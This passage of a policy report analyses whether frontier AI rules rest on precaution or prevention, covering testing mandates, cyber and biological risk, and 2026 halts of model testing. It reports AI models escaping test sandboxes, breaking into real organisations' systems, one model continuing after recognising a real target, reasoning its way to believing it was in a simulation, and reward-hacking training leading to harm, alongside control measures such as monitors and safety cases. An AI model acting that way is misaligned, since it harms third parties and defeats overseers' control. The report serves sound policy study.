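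The ranking can also move a model to a lower tier without the model becoming any safer. If a DeepSeek model were in the strictest tier for cyberattacks and a rival published the weights of a better one, DeepSeek's model would fall to the lowest tier. This is partly reasonable, because attackers would probably use the rival's model anyway. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

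| Rule | Status | Who tests | What can follow from a bad result | Ground its wording implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, EU AI Act | Law | The provider | The provider must reduce the risk; the Commission can have the model restricted or withdrawn | Prevention for actual harms, precaution for foreseeable ones |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | The developer, with independent reviews | The government can block release | Precaution for testing; closer to prevention for blocking |
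| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Regulators can block release, training or internal use | Mostly precaution |
| DeepSeek's conditions | Company policy, no longer on its website | DeepSeek | Delay, a changed model, or no open weights | Precaution |

### Cyberattacks

Labelling a rule by its wording is only a start, because the same rule can cover dangers with very different evidence behind them. The danger with the most evidence is cyberattack. The Business Times mentions a series of breaches and hacks led by AI models in recent months, some during tests, so the link between AI models and break-ins is no longer conjecture.

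A rule against such attacks is therefore closer to prevention than to precaution, but how close depends on the harm lawmakers want to stop. If they want to stop models from breaking into other people's computers, the cause is established and more cases are highly probable. If they want to avert an attack that does more than $1 billion in damage, the evidence is weaker, because a model that can enter one company's network may not be able to disable a power grid. The same test could be preventive for the smaller harm and precautionary for the larger one.

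Evidence about earlier models does not prove that the next one is dangerous. In a case parallel to *Pfizer*, the same court accepted the ban on bacitracin zinc because the drug belonged to a class of antibiotics that research had singled out. Similarly, regulators know that models with certain skills can carry out cyberattacks, and a test shows whether the new model has those skills.

### Biological weapons

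The evidence on biological weapons is less settled. In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work like that needed to make a virus. Of those who could use mid-2025 AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

That is about four people against five, so the trial provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish the work. But so few people succeeded that the result is also compatible with AI help having doubled or halved the success rate.

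The trial also tested only beginners, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its assessment is consistent with the trial, since a model that is of little use to a novice could still greatly help a trained team.

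Precaution is a possible ground for requiring tests before release, because developers who have examined newer AI models report good reasons to think the models might help people carry out biological attacks. Prevention is not, because nobody has established that AI models cause such attacks. A precise rule would specify whether it aims to stop amateurs or experts. Regulators could ask for a larger trial with current models if the concern is amateurs, but experts would require a different test, such as measuring how much time a model saves an experienced virologist.

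### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that an AI system stops pursuing the goals its developers intended and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. It needs a separate assessment because the harm can happen without anyone intending it, and because testers know least about how to measure this risk.

There is some evidence for concern. In some of this year's breaches, models under test attacked real systems that their testers had not meant them to touch. China's standards committee warned in September, according to Actualno, that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being switched off. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes warnings from employees who fear that the newest models are learning to trick the people overseeing them. The breaches are the best of this evidence because outsiders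 can investigate them. But developers could still stop those models afterwards, so the breaches are weak evidence that anyone will lose control permanently.

Tests for this danger are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements of a proposed US federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. Similarly, Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that it bases its red lines, the limits it will not let a model cross, mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion.

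Amodei's waiting period is meant for one route to this harm, full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that this is not yet possible. The waiting period is therefore a clear case of precaution, and the outcome it is meant to prevent is defined more precisely than in most such cases.

A waiting period is useful only if someone learns something from it, and Amodei's exception for safety work would let researchers use the new model to study its risks. It is hard to judge whether 60 to 90 days is long enough while nobody knows which test would be decisive. Infocom reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. That trial may show whether researchers find problems they missed during training, which would be better evidence for a legal waiting period than any argument made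 so far.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, but write that people generally agree it is above zero. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so a lack of certainty cannot excuse inaction. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law, under which states have a positive duty to protect people.

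Trouwborst was not writing about AI, but his view leads to the opposite conclusion. He holds that the precautionary principle covers only the environment, and not even food safety, so it surely would not cover a computer program that helps someone attack a bank.

Druzin and colleagues could reply that a general principle of law does not need as much support from state practice as a customary rule does. But they would still have to show that states accept precaution as a principle for all technologies, and the WTO appeal body's reluctance in the beef dispute suggests that they do not. Trouwborst's view is the safer guide to current law. The argument from the right to life is more promising because it does not depend entirely on how broadly an environmental principle applies.

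A probability above zero is also too low a threshold. Almost any technology has some chance of contributing to a disaster, and the judges in *Pfizer* rejected purely hypothetical risks for that reason. Druzin and colleagues also cite better evidence, a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought that AI could lead to a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Even if that is enough to create a duty, the duty would not determine whether states should try to meet it with tests, a ban, liability rules or a treaty.

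### Acting before the evidence is in

The policy debate is mainly about how much evidence governments should have before they act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set the standard of evidence too high. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that the first AI rules should help produce evidence by making risks easier to identify and study.

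Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, are more sceptical of early restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades. They think that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse, for instance by concentrating AI in a few companies. They prefer making society more resilient to harm from any source, such as by fixing weaknesses in software before attackers find them.

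Like Casper and his colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence, so the two sides disagree less about testing than about what should follow from a bad result. Casper and his colleagues' argument supports requiring companies to look for dangers and report them. It gives less direct support to a power to block release, which is the kind of restriction that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

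Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that safety is not a property of a model alone. A request to write a persuasive email may come from a charity or a fraudster, and testing the model cannot show which. This is a good objection to relying on tests to prevent fraud, but a weaker one to testing whether a model can break into a network without help, because that ability is itself dangerous. The breaches of 2026 strengthen the case for such tests and, just as much, for better computer security.

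### Counting the cost of both errors

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) compares the precautionary principle with a rival that industry groups have promoted in Europe since 2013, under which regulators should take full account of a rule's effect on innovation. He argues that the weak forms of both are compatible because they amount to the same instruction, to consider both the losses from blocking a safe technology and the harm from allowing a dangerous one.

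If *p* is the probability that a model is harmful, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it and *A* the cost of wrongly allowing it, the ratio of expected costs is:

(1 − *p*) × *B* ÷ (*p* × *A*)

In Kaivanto's model, regulators should block a technology if the ratio is very small (a red light) and allow it if the ratio is very large (a green light). In the amber range between these, they should wait and monitor. The width of this range depends on how well harmful technologies can be distinguished from safe ones using the available science.

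Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is harmful. Blocking a safe model would cost $1 billion, and allowing a harmful one would cost $50 billion. The expected cost of blocking the model is then $0.98 billion and the expected cost of allowing it is $1 billion, a ratio of 0.98. If the harm were $5 trillion, the ratio would be about 0.01, which favours blocking the model unless the regulator has very good evidence of safety. If the harm were only $500 million, the ratio would be 98, which favours allowing it.

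When scientists cannot distinguish harmful models from safe ones at all, the amber range disappears. Regulators should then choose red for any ratio below 1 and green for any ratio above it. In the example, they would block the model at a 2 per cent chance of harm and allow it at 1.9 per cent, a difference that nobody could measure. This is a strong argument for developing better tests. Loss of control is so difficult a case because, without reliable tests, the decision depends almost entirely on guesses about probability and cost.

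Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product on a small scale under supervision, are one way to stay in the amber range. They limit the consequences of a mistake while everyone learns. Kaivanto thinks they are unsuitable for general-purpose AI models, which have too many uses for anyone to credibly estimate the consequences of error. His own model has the same problem when regulators apply it to an entire general-purpose system. Regulators can do better by assessing one danger at a time, as DeepSeek does when it ranks a model separately in each area.

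### Testing and liability

Critics also doubt that tests will change what companies do. Mowshowitz worries that neither testing nor auditing has any "teeth", and that a company could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously. One response is to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles present a model in which developers do not bear all the harm their algorithms do to others, and nobody knows in advance how great that harm will be. In this model, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best result for society. But if tests are cheap, mandatory testing together with liability comes close, even when the law limits how much developers have to pay.

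An invented example shows why the two work better together. A company expects to earn $1 billion from a model that has a 10 per cent chance of doing $50 billion of damage to other people. The company would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than $2 billion.

- With liability but no test, it expects to pay 10 per cent of $2 billion, or $200 million. That is less than its earnings, so it releases the model, although the average damage is $5 billion.
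- With a test but no liability, it learns whether the model is harmful but still earns $1 billion by releasing it.
- With both, a bad result means that it would earn $1 billion and pay $2 billion, so it keeps the model back. After a good result it releases the model safely.

The combination fails if the company expects to earn $3 billion, because it would profit from releasing a model it knew was harmful. The bigger the possible harm and profit are compared with what a company can pay, the stronger the case for letting a regulator block the release. Amodei also wants both kinds of rule. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

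### Whether these rules rest on pessimism

Opponents often describe such rules as products of fear. Kaivanto cites a 2019 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, in which Castro and McLaughlin urged policymakers to reject a precautionary principle based on fear, doubt and anxiety in favour of a "hope-based" innovation principle. When Anthropic published its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing or of trying to lock in its dominance.

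The second accusation is about a company's motives, which do not affect whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. It is still a fair reason to check who would benefit from a rule, because a large company can afford tests that might ruin a small one. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt small companies, which weakens the accusation somewhat, but its larger competitors would still have to comply.

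Amodei does not sound like a pessimist in Sandin's sense. He expects great benefits from AI and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks people can make the risks very small by making good choices, and that pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei is too hopeful and asserts that AI can be safe without explaining why.

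A testing requirement does not depend on a pessimistic forecast, whatever its supporters feel. If the pass mark is reachable, a developer can release the model after a good result, whereas someone already sure that the model would do harm would want a ban. Even support for a ban need not be pessimistic. Representative Greg Casar wants Congress to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams reports, but he might think loss of control merely possible and too terrible to risk. His ban would still need either a test to identify such systems or a forecast about which ones people will be unable to control.

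The charge of pessimism is more plausible against arguments that start from a high probability of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor contend that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past extinctions of this kind to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. A government that banned a model based only on these estimates would be relying on a forecast it could not check, but a government does not need them to require a cyber test.

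A testing rule could also be pessimistic if it sets a standard that no model can meet. If a law forbids release until a developer proves that people will never lose control of a model, and nobody knows how to test for that, every model will fail, including the safe ones, and the law will in effect ban frontier models. Lawmakers can avoid this by stating which test result would be good enough or, where no adequate test exists, by setting a temporary limit and funding the research needed to replace it.

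## Restrictions on the testing of AI models

In 2026, several AI models got into the computer systems of uninvolved third parties during tests. These cases contradicted the assumption behind testing requirements that testing a model is safer than releasing it. Developers responded by stopping some tests and attaching conditions to others. The US government also asked two developers to temporarily withhold new models from Britain's official testing body.

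Restrictions on testing are easy to confuse with limits on release. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That request limited who could use the model but left OpenAI free to test it. A halt to testing prevents people from finding out what a model can do, but does not by itself keep the model from customers.

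### Models that left their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

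In these tests, Anthropic told Claude to break into a fictional target and said it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

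The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. Its researchers had deliberately given models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, and Mythos 5 then took unauthorized actions online. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said the model had not escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and found no resulting real-world harm.

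Tests can be riskier than ordinary use because testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. Cyber tests also reward persistence in getting round obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents. If so, a customer using the released version posed less of this danger than a tester did.

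### Why 8 per cent is not a general rate

According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's review gives a rate of about one run in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower, so the institute's count does not establish that AI models misbehave in 8 per cent of tests generally.

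Much of that gap probably comes from differences in test conditions and in what each organisation counted. The institute tested models on finding security weaknesses, with internet access on and safeguards off, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments have no internet connection. The institute also counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. Neither figure measures how often a typical test will hurt someone.

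The rate also depends on which models were tested. One model accounted for nearly all the unsanctioned actions, so the institute would probably have found a much lower rate without it. The sample is also small. With only 122 runs, even if the tests stayed the same and each run were independent of the others, the results would be compatible with a true rate from about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The figure is still good evidence that a very capable model with internet access and no safeguards can overstep its limits often enough for testers to plan for it.

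### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first suspicious transcripts, and had lifted the halt by 31 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company paused its internal tests only briefly and that outside organisations had resumed theirs under new conditions. By default, these organisations must run cyber tests in a sandbox without internet access and check that it is sealed before each evaluation. They must tell the model what it may and may not do, and use a monitor that ends any run in which the model breaks those limits. Before they start, they should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision.

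The halt began as a precaution. Anthropic's staff had good reason for concern, because transcripts suggested that Claude might have reached the internet, but they did not identify the three incidents until the next day. Once they found the open connection, they knew the cause, so keeping the affected tests stopped until somebody closed it was prevention in the legal sense.

Whether the halt was also a precaution in Sandin's sense depends on how probable another break-in was. If one run in 23,500 leads to a break-in, a single further run would almost certainly be harmless, so cancelling it would be a precaution. But 100,000 further runs with the fault unrepaired would have about a 99 per cent chance of causing at least one more break-in, which is too probable for stopping the whole series to count as a precaution. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which is only roughly right,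 since four of the six break-ins came from the same flawed test.

The open connection explains only part of what happened. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. By the end of August it also blamed two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Investigators had not yet established how far the models knew that they were attacking real systems.

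Anthropic reports an experiment that suggests one possible cause of the real incidents. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated, or could have cheated, to earn a high score. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore lead it to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of the incidents.

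Anthropic closed the connection and introduced real-time monitoring as part of the same repair. Closing the connection was prevention because it removed a known cause, while the monitoring is largely precaution because it guards against behaviour that nobody can yet fully explain.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. The first time, in August, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence suggesting that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber danger in its safety policy.

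Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) shows that the restrictions also affected testing. In its research clusters, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 19 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new standards, but a significant number were still on hold until safer environments were available.

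The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped evaluating them with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it needed the time to work on safety and security, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

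Stopping the run in which the model had escaped was prevention, because OpenAI could trace the escape to a fault in its network settings. Stopping the other runs was more precautionary, at least where nobody had found the same fault. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how likely another escape was, but it had good reasons to think one possible. A model had reached the internet only weeks after OpenAI tightened its network restrictions, so there could be other faults even after it fixed the latest one.

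Some limits remained after the pause. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it should train frontier models without live internet access and that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or use. It still tests its defences by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

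### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, soon after its second pause began, OpenAI called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for a standing requirement that developers produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and defines them as arguments about deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well.

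A team that wants to train a model to find security flaws might claim in its safety case that the model will not reach the internet during training. As evidence, the team could show that its computers have no outside connection and that earlier versions of the model tried to get out and failed. The team would also have to explain what would happen if a later version succeeded, for example that a monitor would stop the training run.

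According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require another employee to look for gaps in the safety case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then carry out a review, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

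The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company. They do affect testing, because tests supply much of the evidence for a safety case. OpenAI wants staff to attack the company's own sandboxes using versions of a model taken from a training run, but only "subject to a safety analysis". A test meant to support a safety case therefore needs a smaller safety argument of its own. The team can avoid circularity by starting with a weak version of the model in a doubly sealed environment and using the result to decide whether a stronger version is safe to test.

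Requiring safety cases is mainly precautionary, because the rule would apply to every frontier run, even if no one had found a fault in it. The developer would bear the burden of proof, but would have to show only that the risk is acceptable. The year's escapes are good reason for concern, and the causes of some are known, but OpenAI has not said how likely it thinks further escapes are.

It is still unclear how strict the condition will be. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of ability. In November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability.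 At the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce this.

### Washington's request about British tests

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA carried the news in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

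Anthropic appears to have complied. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

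An unnamed US official gave two reasons for the request. The first was that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The second was that the developers are American companies and that this was already US policy for every new frontier model. The second reason concerns who has authority over the models and doesn't mention a harm.

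The first reason at least suggests an outcome to guard against, which is attacks on American systems that nobody has yet secured. But the official did not explain how testing in Britain would make such attacks more likely, or how probable they were. Mythos 5 had acted without authorization on the live internet in the institute's August test, which could have been one reason for concern. That would be a good argument for making the institute's tests safer, but it would apply equally to an American agency that tested models in the same way.

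The published reasons do not show whether the request was a precaution or pessimism. It was a precaution if officials had good reasons they did not publish, and it may have been little more than pessimism if they simply expected trouble whenever foreigners received a powerful model. It was not prevention, because nobody had established that British tests cause attacks on American systems.

The US government has since reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology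 has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

He credited the reversal to conversations between ministers and technology executives. If the Americans had really been waiting until they had secured their systems, one might have expected them to announce that they had finished, though governments often keep such work secret.

| Restriction | Status in December 2026 | Probability of the harm | Reasons on record | Knowledge of the cause | Ground |
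|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's halt of cyber tests | Lifted by 31 August | Tiny for one run, high for a long series with the fault unrepaired | Transcripts of real break-ins | Open connection found; the models' behaviour only partly explained | Precaution at first, then prevention for the known fault |
| OpenAI's September pause | Ended after 11 days | No published estimate | A model had reached the internet despite earlier repairs | Known for that escape, unknown for any others | Prevention for the known fault, precaution for other runs |
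| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Introduced, but full rigour remains an aim | No published estimate | The year's incidents | Partly known | Mainly precaution |
| Washington's request about the UK institute | Reversed in October | No published estimate | A general wish to secure US systems first | None named | Not prevention; otherwise unsettled |

### What a halt can cost

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. A company plans to release a model that has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw reaches customers, it will cost 1,000. Testing catches 80 per cent of such flaws, and the company can then repair them at no cost. But the tests together have an 8 per cent chance of causing outsiders a harm of 50.

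Testing prevents an expected harm of 40 (5% × 80% × 1,000) and causes an expected harm of 4 (8% × 50). A regulator who stops the tests to protect outsiders but still lets the company release the model therefore increases the total expected harm by 36.

| Choice | Average loss from the flaw | Average loss from testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then release | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Release without testing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
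| Neither test nor release | 0 | 0 | 0, plus the lost benefit of the model |
| Halt both, make the tests safer, then test and release | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5, plus the cost of the delay |

If the company also holds back the model, the flaw can't hurt any customers. Never releasing the model is the better choice only if its benefits are worth less than 14. The last row assumes that a short halt lets engineers reduce the chance that testing causes harm from 8 to 1 per cent. The halt is then worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 3.5.

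The 8 per cent in this example is the chance of harm over the whole round of tests. Replacing it with the institute's figure would be a serious mistake, because that figure is a share of runs. If each of 100 runs had an 8 per cent chance of doing a harm of 50, testing would do 400 of harm on average and save only 40. The institute's figure can't be used as the chance of harm per run either, because the institute counted unsanctioned actions and found no real-world harm from them.

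Stopping tests while still releasing the model can be right if the tests are dangerous enough. With the other numbers unchanged, the possible harm from testing would have to be more than 500, which is half the harm from the flaw. That might be true of a model that could escape from a test and do irreversible damage, especially if its safeguards would have prevented this after release.

### The case for restricting tests

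People who want to restrict tests can point out that models are most dangerous during testing, because their safeguards have been removed and no one yet knows what they can do. The outsiders who might suffer have not agreed to the risk, and this lack of consent is one of the conditions that Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar set for appealing to precaution. Outsiders may not even notice that a test has affected them. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

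A halt also lets engineers repair a fault before thousands more runs repeat the danger. If the model stays off the market in the meantime, the main drawback is the delay, and much of that burden falls on the company. The case for a halt will grow stronger if models become more capable, because one escape could then do far more damage than any of the escapes in 2026.

### The case against restricting them

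The main objection is that stopping a test does not make a model safer. Its abilities and tendencies stay the same, and people know less about them. Anthropic uses cyber test results to design safeguards for its released models, and it learned from test transcripts how recklessly some models could behave. Amodei's proposed waiting period largely avoids this problem because it exempts safety work.

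A halt can also affect independent testers more than developers. Anthropic describes its pause of internal cyber tests as brief, so for part of the summer it could apparently test its own unreleased models while outside evaluators could not. A company that stops on its own may also fall behind a less careful one. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained about having to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

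Attaching conditions to tests is usually better than banning them, but it can also make them less informative. A test without internet access is less realistic, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens. In the invented example, if sealing the tests removed all danger to outsiders but reduced the share of flaws caught from 80 to 70 per cent, the value of testing would fall from 36 to 35.

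On balance, there is a good case for restricting testing when the halt is short, somebody has a specific fault to repair, and the model is not released in the meantime. The case is much weaker when people keep using the model. Washington's request was close to the second situation, because some American organisations had Mythos 5.1 while the British institute did not. US authorities may have tested the model themselves, in which case the main loss was a second opinion.

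A second round of testing is worth less than the first, but it can still be worthwhile. In the example, suppose American testers have already caught 80 per cent of flaws and British testers would catch half of the rest. The British tests would prevent an average loss of 5 and, at the same risk to outsiders, cause an average loss of 4. If the British cut the chance of harm to 1 per cent, the loss their tests caused would average only 0.5. An American government worried about how the institute ran its tests could therefore have asked it to run them more safely and kept nearly all of the benefit.
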